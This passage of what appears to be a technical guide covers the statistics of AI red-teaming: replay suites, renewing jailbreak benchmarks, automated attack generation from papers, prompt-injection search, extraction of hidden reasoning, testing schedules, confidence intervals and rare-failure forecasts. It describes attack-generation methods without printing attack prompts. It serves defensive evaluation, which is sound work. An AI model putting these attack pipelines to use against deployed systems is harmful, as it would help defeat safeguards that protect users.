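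Red teams could run that test on records they already have by drawing random samples of 20, 40, 60 and more from their confirmed successes, counting the families in each, and plotting the counts against sample size. If they published the curve along with the number of families seen exactly once and exactly twice, readers could calculate the Good–Turing and Chao1 estimates. Two teams that used the same labelling rule could also compare their lists of families and apply capture–recapture, which can't be done with success rates alone.

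## How often to generate new attacks

An estimate of the attack families a campaign missed applies to one attacker and one version of the target. Developers change their products every few weeks, and new attacking models and techniques keep appearing, so testers have to decide when to test again. They also have to decide whether to rerun existing attacks or generate new ones, because the two find different problems.

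### Replaying old attacks

A *replay suite* is a stored set of earlier attacks that testers run again on each new version of the target. They use it to find *regressions*, which are weaknesses that a later change has reopened or made worse. If 3 of 80 stored attacks work on last month's email assistant and 20 work on this month's, the update has probably weakened the assistant's defenses. The comparison is fair because both versions face the same attacks, and it takes little compute because the attacker doesn't have to search for new ones.

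A low replay score is evidence that old fixes still hold, but weak evidence that the target would resist a new attack. For example, the model that Samvelyan and colleagues retrained resisted nearly all their stored attacks but was much weaker against attacks found by a new search.

Anthropic built a replay suite for Anvil to compare versions of the classifiers that protect its models' hidden reasoning. According to 智东西, the suite has 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. It cut testing time from about a day to three hours and still ranked the defences in the same order of strength. The matching order supports using the suite to choose between classifiers, but it doesn't show that the suite gives the same success rates as a full campaign.

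The suite reuses strategies, but Anvil still sends new requests within each session. The researchers measured how many requests Anvil needed before half of the sessions had produced a substantial leak. For Claude Opus 5.5, this number rose from 2,631 with an early version of the classifiers to 9,003 with the current one. For Claude Fable 5.1, it rose from 1,254 to 3,764.

Anthropic also replayed a fixed set of attack requests word for word. As the classifiers improved, the share they missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. In real traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract hidden reasoning fell from 33.8% to 0% on Fable 5.1, but only from 18.6% to 8.1% on Claude Opus 5. The replay and traffic figures measure different things, and Anthropic made other improvements to its safeguards over the same period, but the near-zero replay rate was still a poor estimate of how often real attacks on Opus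 5 succeeded.

### How fixed attack sets lose force

A fixed set of attacks becomes less effective when developers train on it or on similar attacks. Wallace and colleagues explain that because collections of attacks are limited in size, a model can learn to resist the patterns in them and still be vulnerable to an attacker that adapts. In Luo and Han's tests, persona templates worked on a 2023 model but hardly ever on two later ones. Such results compare different models rather than one product over time, so they can't show how many months a set of attacks stays useful.

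Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, designed a benchmark that testers can renew by rerunning a program. The program takes 200 harmful goals from HarmBench and runs several existing attack methods, including TAP, against four small open models to produce a large pool of prompts. It counts how many of the four models each prompt breaks, keeps the 500 prompts that break the most, and uses them to test other models. Before each rerun, testers add new models or attack methods.

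The researchers compared their prompts with existing sets on ten models that had played no part in building the benchmark.

| Set of prompts | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| HarmBench, a fixed set | 18.4% |
| Persona prompts, a fixed set | 27.4% |
| WildJailbreaks, a fixed set | 63.2% |
| Newly generated attacks, chosen at random | 53.1% |
| Newly generated attacks, chosen by success on the four small models | 81.8% |

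The new benchmark was much stronger than the fixed sets, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age. Newly generated attacks chosen at random did worse than WildJailbreaks, so the new benchmark's lead depended on the selection step. Zhang and colleagues also found that using more models and attack methods to build the benchmark raised its success rate on other models. They infer that renewal will keep the benchmark effective as models improve, but they did not track it over time.

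Renewing the attacks makes it harder to compare scores over time. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark without any of its original prompts, the new ranking of the ten models had a correlation of 0.822 with the old one, meaning that 4 of the 45 pairs of models switched order. A renewed set can give a similar ranking, but a change in one product's success rate could come from the product or the new attacks. Testers can separate the two by running both sets once on the same version of the product.

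A replay suite should include the best prompts for each goal, since a regression can affect any goal. The 500 strongest prompts overall covered only 77.5% of the goals. When the researchers instead chose the best prompts for each goal in turn, the set covered every goal and still had a success rate of 73.3%.

### Adding newly published attacks

New techniques appear in research papers all the time, and testers can add them to an existing attacker. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, automated this work in five steps:

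1. The program searches an academic database for papers on jailbreaks from the past year.
2. A language model scores each paper on how novel its method is, how much it differs from the attacks already in the program's library, and how well it reportedly worked.
3. For the best papers, the model proposes attacks that need only text access. Some combine ideas from several papers.
4. The model writes code for each attack and tries it on a sample of HarmBench requests. If fewer than 30% succeed, it revises the code.
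5. Attacks that pass join the library, and the program keeps a record of how well each one works.

The program started with four attacks that people had designed and added eight more. Against Llama 3.1 70B, it succeeded on 75% of requests with the four original attacks, 78% with only the new ones and 82% with all of them. (The paper's text gives 86% for the full library, but its tables give 82%.)

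This is modest evidence for adding new attacks. With 240 requests, chance alone could produce a difference of about seven percentage points. The full library also had three times as many attacks as the original, so the gain may come from variety rather than newness. Zhou and colleagues tested one round of additions, not months of updates, although they call their method "lifelong".

The stronger argument is that adding attacks takes few model calls. Adding the eight attacks took 82 calls, compared with about 14 to test each request. However, testers with a robust target should lower the 30% threshold. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the full program succeeded on only 28% of requests, so an attack could miss the threshold and still be one of the best available.

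### A simple model of the delay

No published experiment appears to compare how long new failures go unnoticed when the same attacker is run weekly, monthly and quarterly against a changing product. The closest research concerns continuous fuzzing, in which software projects automatically fuzz their code as it changes. *Raise or Check?* (2026) is about predicting when such a project needs additional fuzzing. For AI systems, a simple model can at least show what the delay in noticing failures depends on.

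Suppose testers run a campaign every *T* months, and each campaign has a probability *d* of finding a given new failure. If the failure appears at a random time, the next campaign is *T*/2 months away on average. It takes 1/*d* campaigns on average to find the failure, so after the first one there are 1/*d* − 1 further waits of *T* months:

mean delay = *T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2)

The table gives the mean delay in months.

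| Campaigns | *d* = 0.1 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 9.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Every three months | 28.5 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Every six months | 57 | 9 | 3.7 | 3 |

Raising *d* from 0.5 to 1 cuts the delay by two-thirds, as much as testing three times as often would. If *d* is zero, testing more often doesn't help. For example, an attacker that writes only text will never find a failure that requires an image.

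The model assumes that all failures are equally easy to find, so it underestimates the mean delay. If half the failures have a *d* of 0.9 and half have a *d* of 0.1, the average *d* is still 0.5, but the mean delay is about 5*T* instead of 1.5*T*, and nearly all of it comes from the hard failures. Repeated campaigns with the same attacker also tend to miss the same failures, so a second campaign finds more if it uses a different method or attacking model.

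#### Many small campaigns or a few large ones

With a fixed budget, more frequent campaigns have to be smaller, which lowers *d*. Suppose a team can afford 1,000 attempts a month, and each attempt has an independent 1 in 3,000 chance of exposing a particular failure. Monthly campaigns of 1,000 attempts would find it after 3.0 months on average, and quarterly campaigns of 3,000 after 3.2 months. Campaigns every six months would take 3.9 months on average, and yearly campaigns 6.2 months.

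Moving from monthly to quarterly campaigns therefore does very little harm in this example. It may even help, because each campaign takes time to set up and an adaptive attacker learns more in a long run than in a short one. Waiting a year is much worse, because most failures then go undiscovered until the next campaign, which is almost certain to find them.

### The rising cost of repeating the same search

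An unchanged method also finds less over time. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied this in software testing, running two fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs for more than four years of computing time. *UltraFuzz* (2020) summarises their result as an empirical law that finding the same bugs faster takes proportionally more machines, but finding more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more. Böhme and Falk compare this to collecting baseball cards, where the first few are easy to find and each new one takes longer.

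Suppose a target has one failure that each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of exposing, another with a 1 in 200 chance, another with a 1 in 400 chance, and so on. Each failure then takes, on average, twice as many attempts to find as the one before, so the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of failures found. A team that doubles its attempts can expect to find about one more failure, however many it has already found.

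The growth of code coverage fits this pattern. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which coverage grew roughly with the logarithm of time. *UltraFuzz* reports an exception to the first half of the law. When many fuzzers worked together efficiently, they sped up by a factor greater than the number of machines. Attack sessions that share their findings might gain in the same way, but testers would then lose the independent sessions they need to estimate unseen families.

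Further testing can still be worthwhile despite the law, because a new place to search or a new method can make flaws easier to find again. In *A Case Study on Automated Fuzz Target Generation for Large Codebases* (2019), most bugs turned up shortly after the fuzzer started on each new part of the code, so the time it spent on each part mattered less. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) presents a mathematical model of how people and programs discover security flaws. In the model, more creative methods find more flaws in the long run, even if they are slower.

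These results may not apply to attacks on language models, because a fuzzer mostly makes random changes, while an attacking model can analyze why an attempt failed. Still, if several campaigns in a row find only variations of known attacks, the testers should change the attacker before running another campaign.

### Events that should trigger new attacks

A fixed schedule alone is a poor guide for generating new attacks, because the risk of new failures rises when the target or attackers' capabilities change.

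| Event | What to run |
|---|---|
| New model | The replay suite and a full new campaign |
| New tool, data source or permission | The replay suite, and new goals and attacks that use the addition |
| New or changed filter | The replay suite, then adaptive attacks on the filter |
| Newly published technique | That technique on every goal where it could apply |
| Stronger attacking model | A full new campaign, even if the target has not changed |
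| Successful attack in real use | Variations of that attack, which then joins the replay suite |

A new tool or data source gives outsiders another place to insert an attack, and a new permission can make an existing weakness more serious. If the email assistant starts reading web pages, testing it only with attacks in emails is no longer enough. If it can also make payments, a stranger's instruction that used to produce only a strange summary could lose someone money. The replay suite contains no attacks on these additions, so the testers have to write new ones.

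Testing a filter requires adaptive attacks because developers often tune filters on known examples. Replaying old attacks shows whether a new filter stops them, but an attacker can look for wording that the filter doesn't block. Replays are also good for finding regressions, where a new filter performs worse than the one it replaces.

A new attacking model is a reason to retest a target, even if the target hasn't changed. At OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues trained a series of increasingly strong attackers over six months and used them in training every production model since GPT-5.2. When they finished GPT-Red, it found working attacks against all the earlier GPT-5 models, including ones that had trained against its predecessors. A good score for one of those models would then have been out of date, even though the model was the same. Anvil also gets better results when it runs on newer versions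 of Claude.

Newly published techniques call for a quick response because outsiders can read the same papers, and real attacks are even more urgent. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described plans to respond rapidly to new jailbreaks by retraining its classifiers and testing them against the newly discovered patterns. The follow-up should include new attacks from the same family, because testing only the exact text of the reported attack would miss close variations.

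### False alarms from frequent tests

Frequent tests also produce more false alarms. Suppose a team replays its suite every week and compares the success rate with a baseline, using a statistical test that wrongly reports a regression 5% of the time. If the target never changes and the weekly results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

The team should expect two or three false alarms a year. If it also checks ten attack families separately each week, it should expect about 26. Engineers who keep investigating regressions that don't exist may start to ignore the alarms.

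This problem affects comparisons between rates. If a campaign finds an attack that forwards the test file and a person confirms it, the finding is real no matter how many campaigns the team ran.

One remedy is a stricter threshold. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per week, the chance of any false alarm in a year falls to about 5%, but the test misses more real regressions. With 400 independent attempts per version and a success rate of 5%, the rate has to rise by about 2.5 percentage points to trigger an alarm at the 5% threshold and by about 4.8 points at the 0.1% threshold.

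A second run is often a better use of effort. The team can keep the 5% threshold for the first test and, after an alarm, repeat the suite with fresh replies and a 2% threshold. Both tests will give a false alarm in the same week only 0.1% of the time. The team should also replay the suite on the old version during the second run. If the old version's rate has risen too, the cause is probably the judge or the test software.

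Testers tracking many attack families can use Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false. This is less strict than trying to avoid every false alarm.

#### Passing by repetition

Repeated tests can also make an unsafe version look acceptable. Suppose a release has to keep the attack success rate below a set limit, and a version that is slightly too weak has a 20% chance of passing by luck. If the developers can rerun the test until the version passes, it has a 67% chance of passing within five tries. The developers should therefore decide in advance how many runs count, and report every run.

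Small changes between runs make this worse, because the developers gradually fit the product to the test. One protection is a *holdout set*, a group of attacks that they don't use during development. Skye and Eam used one when they had an AI agent improve the safety of a small model. The agent could test its work on 338 questions any number of times, but a separate set of 337 stayed unused until the agent had committed to a final version. A holdout set loses its value if the developers study its results and then use it again, so it needs new attacks too.

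### Current rules on timing

Most of the formal deadlines concern reports and risk assessments. They don't require developers to generate new attacks at a particular interval.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. The report describes its models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis in two situations:

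- It releases a model that is significantly more capable than all those for which it has publicly analysed the relevant risks.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automating research, than any it has publicly analysed. In this case it has 30 days.

For jailbreaks, the policy lists red teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence as ways of "continually assessing" the threat, but sets no interval. A reader of a risk report therefore has to check the dates of both the attacks and the report.

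Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months. Anthropic finished one round three days late and said the extra time had improved the tests. In October 2024, it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In the delay model, this meant accepting a longer *T* to protect *d*. Those evaluations measured what the models could do, but the same trade-off applies to generating attacks.

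A good testing schedule combines regular dates with events that trigger extra tests. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, takes this approach to safety reports. The version published in July 2025 asks signatories to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as for a model that has not changed. Signatories must also update a report when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, for instance after further training, access to new tools or a serious incident. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

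Governments have timed their pre-release tests more by new versions than by the calendar. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers before the company deployed them on models such as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic kept giving them access to newer versions, and they found vulnerabilities both before and after deployment, so a single test before release would have missed the later ones.

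### A schedule for a monthly release

Suppose the company behind the email assistant releases a new version every month. It has a replay suite of 80 attacks and runs each attack five times, because the assistant can respond differently to the same email. A reasonable schedule would be:

| When | What to run | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | The replay suite on the live product | 400 |
| Before each release | The replay suite on the old and new versions | 800 |
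| Before two releases in every three | A small new campaign aimed at what has changed | 1,000 |
| Before every third release | A full new campaign with several methods and the best available attacking model | 5,000 |
| After a trigger | The tests for that event, without waiting for the next date | Varies |

The weekly replay is useful even when the company hasn't changed anything, because the assistant may depend on another company's model or on outside tools, whose owners can update them without notice. The team follows up any alarm with a second run, as described above, which keeps the chance of a false alarm from the weekly tests at about 5% a year.

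Suppose a small campaign has a 30% chance of finding a new failure in a release, a full one has a 70% chance, and the campaigns are independent. The schedule will then catch about 43% of such failures before users receive them. If those failures count as zero months, the average failure will stay in the live product for 1.2 months before the team finds it. With only the small campaigns every month, or only the full ones every three months, the average would be about 2.3 months.

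The company should decide before each campaign which results will block a release. For this product, one confirmed attack that sends a private file to a stranger could be enough, while a small rise in the replay rate might only require a second run. When a fix is ready, the testers should run new variations of the attack as well as the original, since the fix may block only the original wording.

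After each full campaign, the team adds the best confirmed attacks for each goal and attack family to the replay suite and removes near-copies. It keeps some of the new attacks in a holdout set that the developers can't see. It then runs the old and new suites on the same version, so that next month's score has a baseline.

If a much stronger attacking model becomes available a month after a full campaign, the team should run the next campaign right away on the current version of the product. It should also run the old attacker on that version with the same budget. If only the new attacker finds more than before, the product has probably not become weaker, but its earlier score overstates how well it resists current attackers.

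## Putting a confidence interval on a safety score

A score can change from one campaign to the next even if the target stays the same, because the testers may choose different goals or the attacker may have a luckier run. Confidence intervals can account for both sources of variation, but not for attackers that nobody has tried.

### Six broken goals out of 200

After people removed the judge's false successes, the example test had 6 broken goals out of 200, or 3%. A standard confidence interval for such small percentages is the *Wilson interval*:

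(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the measured share, *n* is the number of goals and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 6 of 200 goals, it runs from 1.4% to 6.4%.

The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 0.6% to 5.4%. It calculates the uncertainty from the measured share alone, so a sample that happens to contain few weak goals also looks more precise than it is. If the attacker breaks no goals, the interval is 0% to 0%. Current guidance warns against using the formula for small tests. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) cites 2025 work by Bowyer and colleagues showing that such intervals are unreliable for evaluations with a few hundred items or fewer.

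If the attacker breaks none of the 200 goals, the true share of broken goals could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence, by the same calculation that limited the judge's missed successes. This limit is roughly 3/*n*, so testers who want to claim a share below 0.1% need about 3,000 goals without a single success.

### Why 5,000 attempts are not 5,000 independent tests

The example test made 25 attempts at each goal, or 5,000 in total. If none had succeeded, 3/*n* with *n* = 5,000 would give an upper limit of 0.06% on the success rate per attempt. This limit would be far too low, because attempts at the same goal tend to succeed or fail together. If the assistant reliably refuses to delete messages, the 25th attempt to make it delete one adds little information to the first 24.

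Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of attempts per goal and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a goal are. If *ρ* is 0, attempts at the same goal are no more alike than attempts at different goals. If *ρ* is 1, all the attempts at a goal have the same result. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative. With *m* = 25 and *ρ* = 0.5, the design effect is 13, so 5,000 attempts are worth about 385. The upper limit then rises from 0.06% to about 0.8%.

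A campaign with no successes can't be used to estimate *ρ*, so the testers have to take it from earlier campaigns. In the example test, the 15 confirmed successes give a *ρ* of about 0.25, mainly because ten of them were on one goal. The resulting design effect of about 7 widens the 95% interval for the success rate per attempt (0.3%) from 0.2%–0.5% to 0.1%–1.0%.

Large evaluations have the same problem. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six jailbreak defences on six models and collected 13,800 records, all from the same 100 prompts. With 138 records per prompt, even a *ρ* of 0.1 would make an average over all the records about as precise as one over 940 independent records.

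### Goals that share a source

Counting each goal once avoids treating repeated attempts as independent, but the goals can also be too alike. If a language model wrote the 200 goals as ten variations on each of 20 ideas, and *ρ* within an idea is 0.5, they give about as much information as 36 independent goals. The interval around 3% then runs from 0.6% to 14%.

Qiu measured this effect on maths problems made from templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

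Miller advised evaluators in 2024 to use *clustered* standard errors for questions that share a source, which means treating the source as the unit instead of the question. Dinu and Zeba use a related method alongside Wilson intervals, resampling whole cases to see how much the score varies. Both methods need many sources. In a coding test where Qiu drew 40 tasks from only two software projects, resampling whole projects produced intervals that contained the true score 53% of the time.

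When there are few sources, testers can estimate *ρ* from other data before they run the test. Qiu estimated it from 15 separate maths questions and widened the intervals by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for scores based on single attempts. The correction worked less well for scores that count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. With ten templates, those intervals contained the true score only 76% of the time. The share of goals broken in 25 attempts is the same type of score, so testers should not rely on the correction there. Writing goals from many different sources is safer.

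### Differences between runs of the same attacker

An attacker based on a language model can take a different path each time it runs. To measure the effect of this variation, Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four AI models each attack the same deliberately vulnerable computer 100 times. The target was ordinary software, not an AI system. Its weaknesses never changed, so the study isolates variation in the attackers. A run counted as a full success if the model broke into all three of the computer's services.

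| Attacking model | Full successes in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 |

Earlier studies of this kind typically ran each model between one and ten times, according to a survey that Erdem cites. With three runs, the Qwen model would have had a 42% chance of never fully succeeding, and the testers might have concluded that the target was safe from it. If Gemini and GPT-4o-mini had each been run once, they would have had the same result more than half the time, although one succeeds far more often than the other.

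More runs would not fix the kind of error in Claude's figure. Anthropic's servers were overloaded during its session, and failed requests cut short 39 of the 100 runs. The other 61 all succeeded. The 95% interval for Claude is 51% to 70%, but it mostly reflects how often the service was available that night. An early draft of the study counted these failures as safety refusals. Testers should check the logs of failed runs before they calculate an interval.

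Search programs can vary even more. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that saves promising situations and returns to them later, to look for prompt injections that worked on GPT-4o-mini. They ran two versions with five random seeds each (a seed is the number that starts a program's random choices). Each run produced between 0 and 16 findings. One version averaged 4.6 findings and the other 1.8, but this difference is about as large as its standard error, so five seeds were not enough to tell which version was better.

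These findings were also only alarms from an automatic detector, and 70% to 90% of the alarms in the study were false. Bhatt and colleagues report that the averages settled after three or four seeds, but they acknowledge that they tried only one order of seeds and calculated no confidence intervals.

The study's other comparisons show how results from a single seed can mislead. Bhatt and colleagues report that giving the program bonus points for promising behaviour cut its findings by 94%, from 16 to 1. They measured this with seed 42, which had produced the most findings of the ten runs. The average was 4.6, so a drop from 16 would have been likely even without the bonus points.

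### How many campaigns to run

The simplest way to measure this variation is to repeat the whole campaign from the beginning, without carrying over anything the attacker learned. If *R* campaigns have an average score *x̄* and a standard deviation *s*, the 95% interval for the average is

*x̄* ± *t* × *s* / √*R*

where *t* is a multiplier from Student's *t* distribution, which is larger when there are few campaigns because *s* is itself uncertain.

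| Campaigns | Interval extends this far on each side |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 standard deviations |
| 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 0.5 |

Five campaigns are a reasonable minimum for a published score, because the interval shrinks quickly up to that point and slowly afterwards. Ten or more are better for comparing two attackers or two versions of a target. Three are enough to show that results vary widely, but too few to measure the variation.

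Suppose the team in the example repeats its campaign four times with the same 200 goals, and the five campaigns break 6, 1, 13, 3 and 7 goals. The average is 6 goals, or 3%, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 5.8%. If the team had run only one of these campaigns, it could have reported a rate as low as 0.5% or as high as 6.5%.

The team could also count the goals that at least one of the five campaigns broke. This count is useful for finding weaknesses, but it is a score for 125 attempts per goal, not 25.

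The number of campaigns needed to find a rare failure at least once depends on how often a single campaign finds it. If one campaign in four exposes the failure, finding it with 95% confidence takes 11 independent campaigns. Four are enough if 61% of campaigns expose it.

If five full campaigns cost too much, the team can divide its budget among five smaller ones. An adaptive attacker then has less time to learn in each, so the average score may fall, but the team will know how much it varies. More runs of one method eventually stop finding new kinds of attack. When Bhatt and colleagues ran up to 100 copies of their program with different seeds and no filter on the target, the number of attack types stopped rising at four after about 20 copies, though the number of attacks kept rising, from 10 to 54.

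### From one attempt to a thousand

Testers often need to know what an attacker could achieve with many more attempts than the test allowed. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

As Dinu and Zeba note, this formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose that two of the 200 goals have a 10% chance per attempt and the other 198 can't be broken. The average is still 0.1%, but an attacker who makes all 1,000 attempts at one randomly chosen goal has only a 1% chance of success. An attacker who would accept any goal can make five attempts at each and has a 65% chance. A few weak goals are therefore a much smaller risk from an attacker who wants one particular goal than from one who would accept any of them.

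Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for these differences between goals. Their method, SABER, assumes that the chances of success follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *α* and *β*. The testers make *n* attempts at each goal and find the curve that best fits the number of successes per goal. They then estimate the share of goals broken in *N* attempts as

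ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

A small *α* means that almost every attempt fails on many of the goals, so the share of goals broken grows slowly with more attempts. If 40% of goals break within 100 attempts and *α* is 0.3, the formula predicts that about 70% will break within 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests with three attackers, two older target models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the share of requests that would be broken within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The usual method, which applies the independence formula to each request's measured success rate, had an average error of 12.04 points. Its forecasts are too low because a request with no successes in 100 attempts has a measured rate of zero, so the method predicts that it will never be broken.

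SABER also gives a confidence interval, which testers get by putting the lower and upper limits for *α* into the formula. If *α* could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, the forecast in the example would range from 62% to 76%. This interval is somewhat too narrow, because the calculation treats the starting figure of 40% as exact.

The evidence for SABER comes from weakly defended targets. In all 12 combinations of attacker, target and judge, the attacker broke more than 72% of the requests within 1,000 attempts. The formula's predicted success rate also approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, which implies that no goal is completely safe. That may be wrong for a target with 3% of its goals broken, and six broken goals are too few to estimate *α* precisely.

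The judge's false positives also build up over many attempts, so a forecast for 1,000 attempts can be too high even if the formula is right.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer may test 1,000 prompts before a release and then receive millions from users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst of those prompts will be, even if no tested prompt has produced a failure. They rely on the fact that a model can respond differently each time it gets the same prompt. A prompt that seems harmless may still have a small chance of producing a harmful reply, which they call its *elicitation probability*. Their method has four steps:

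1. Draw a sample of prompts from the kind the model will receive in use, and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, and convert the score at that point back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of *n* prompts.

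Step 3 relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, such as the highest flood in a century. The theory predicts that the highest values in many kinds of data fall close to such a line. If the line passes through a probability of 0.1% for the top 1 in 100 prompts and 1% for the top 1 in 1,000, it predicts 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

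Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model generated 100,000 requests. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to make forecasts, then checked the forecasts against up to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off.

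Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would write one specific sentence, because this takes little compute, but a real failure can take many forms. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would have more than a 50% probability of producing that term.

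The forecasts have no confidence intervals, although they depend on only ten prompts and can change with the sample. Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they used to make them. Forecasting from thousands of prompts to billions would extend the line much further. The method also assumes that the prompts a model receives in use come from the same source as the tested ones. An attacker who changes tactics after each refusal breaks this assumption, so the forecasts are more useful for estimating the risk from ordinary users and from attackers who repeat a fixed method.

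### Newer methods for measuring small probabilities

The expensive part of such a forecast is step 1, since measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 by plain repetition takes tens of thousands of replies per prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced this cost with *importance sampling*. They sample replies from an altered copy of the target that gives harmful replies more often, and correct for the alteration afterwards:

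estimate = average of *h*(*x*) × *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)

where *h*(*x*) is 1 if the judge rates reply *x* harmful and 0 if not, *P*(*x*) is the probability that the original model would write it, and *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the altered copy would. A harmful reply that the copy is 100 times as likely to write counts as one hundredth of a failure. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition, but testers need the model's weights to make the altered copy.

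The same study shows how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it takes only one reply per prompt. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When they took only its most likely reply to each, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each, 74% of the requests got at least one reply that the judge rated harmful. Judge errors may account for part of the increase, because a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce at least one false success on 63% of the requests.

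Small changes in wording can also affect how likely a model is to reply harmfully. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to make it more effective. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the most effective paraphrase. A low probability for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the probability is low for other wordings of the same request.

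Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case among unseen prompts and report that the forecasts were accurate. This test was probably too easy, because they divided the paraphrases at random, so versions of nearly every request were in both the data for making the forecast and the data for checking it. Qiu warns against this mistake and recommends dividing the data by source.

Importance sampling can fail when the altered copy misses some of the ways the original fails. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can then become very unstable or collapse, even though the sample contains many failures. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and periodically shift the sampling budget towards unfinished replies that seem more likely to end in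 the failure.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) presents RARETRAP, a program that estimates the probability of rare events in models that testers can reach only through text. It divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. The program generates random prompts, keeps the ones that lead to the most severe behaviour, varies them, and repeats this with a higher threshold. If it keeps the top 10% in each of three rounds, and 30% of the final prompts cross the last threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.03%. RARETRAP needed as few as 200 evaluations and also worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

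Eshra and colleagues tested RARETRAP on wasteful behaviour, such as extremely long replies, not on harmful content. Its probabilities apply to its own random prompts, which are unlike what people write, and the researchers say these probabilities do not estimate how often a failure would occur in use. The method is better suited to comparing models on the same artificial prompts.

### What no interval covers

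These intervals and forecasts apply only to attackers like the one in the test. Repeating the same campaign a thousand times would make the interval very narrow, but it still wouldn't measure how well the system resists a better attacker. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that automated attacks have broken defences that had withstood thousands of hours of human testing.

No sample of past attackers is representative of future ones, so there is no formula for this uncertainty. Testers can use the strongest attacker available and report how much effort it needed. A developer can then judge which attackers could be capable of the same effort.

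### Measuring effort instead of success

Effort-based measures are most useful when successes are very rare. The two most common are the time until the first finding and the number of findings per hour or per thousand attempts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used these measures to compare four versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with weapons. Human red-teamers tried to find a jailbreak that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A finding counted as high-risk if the model answered more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

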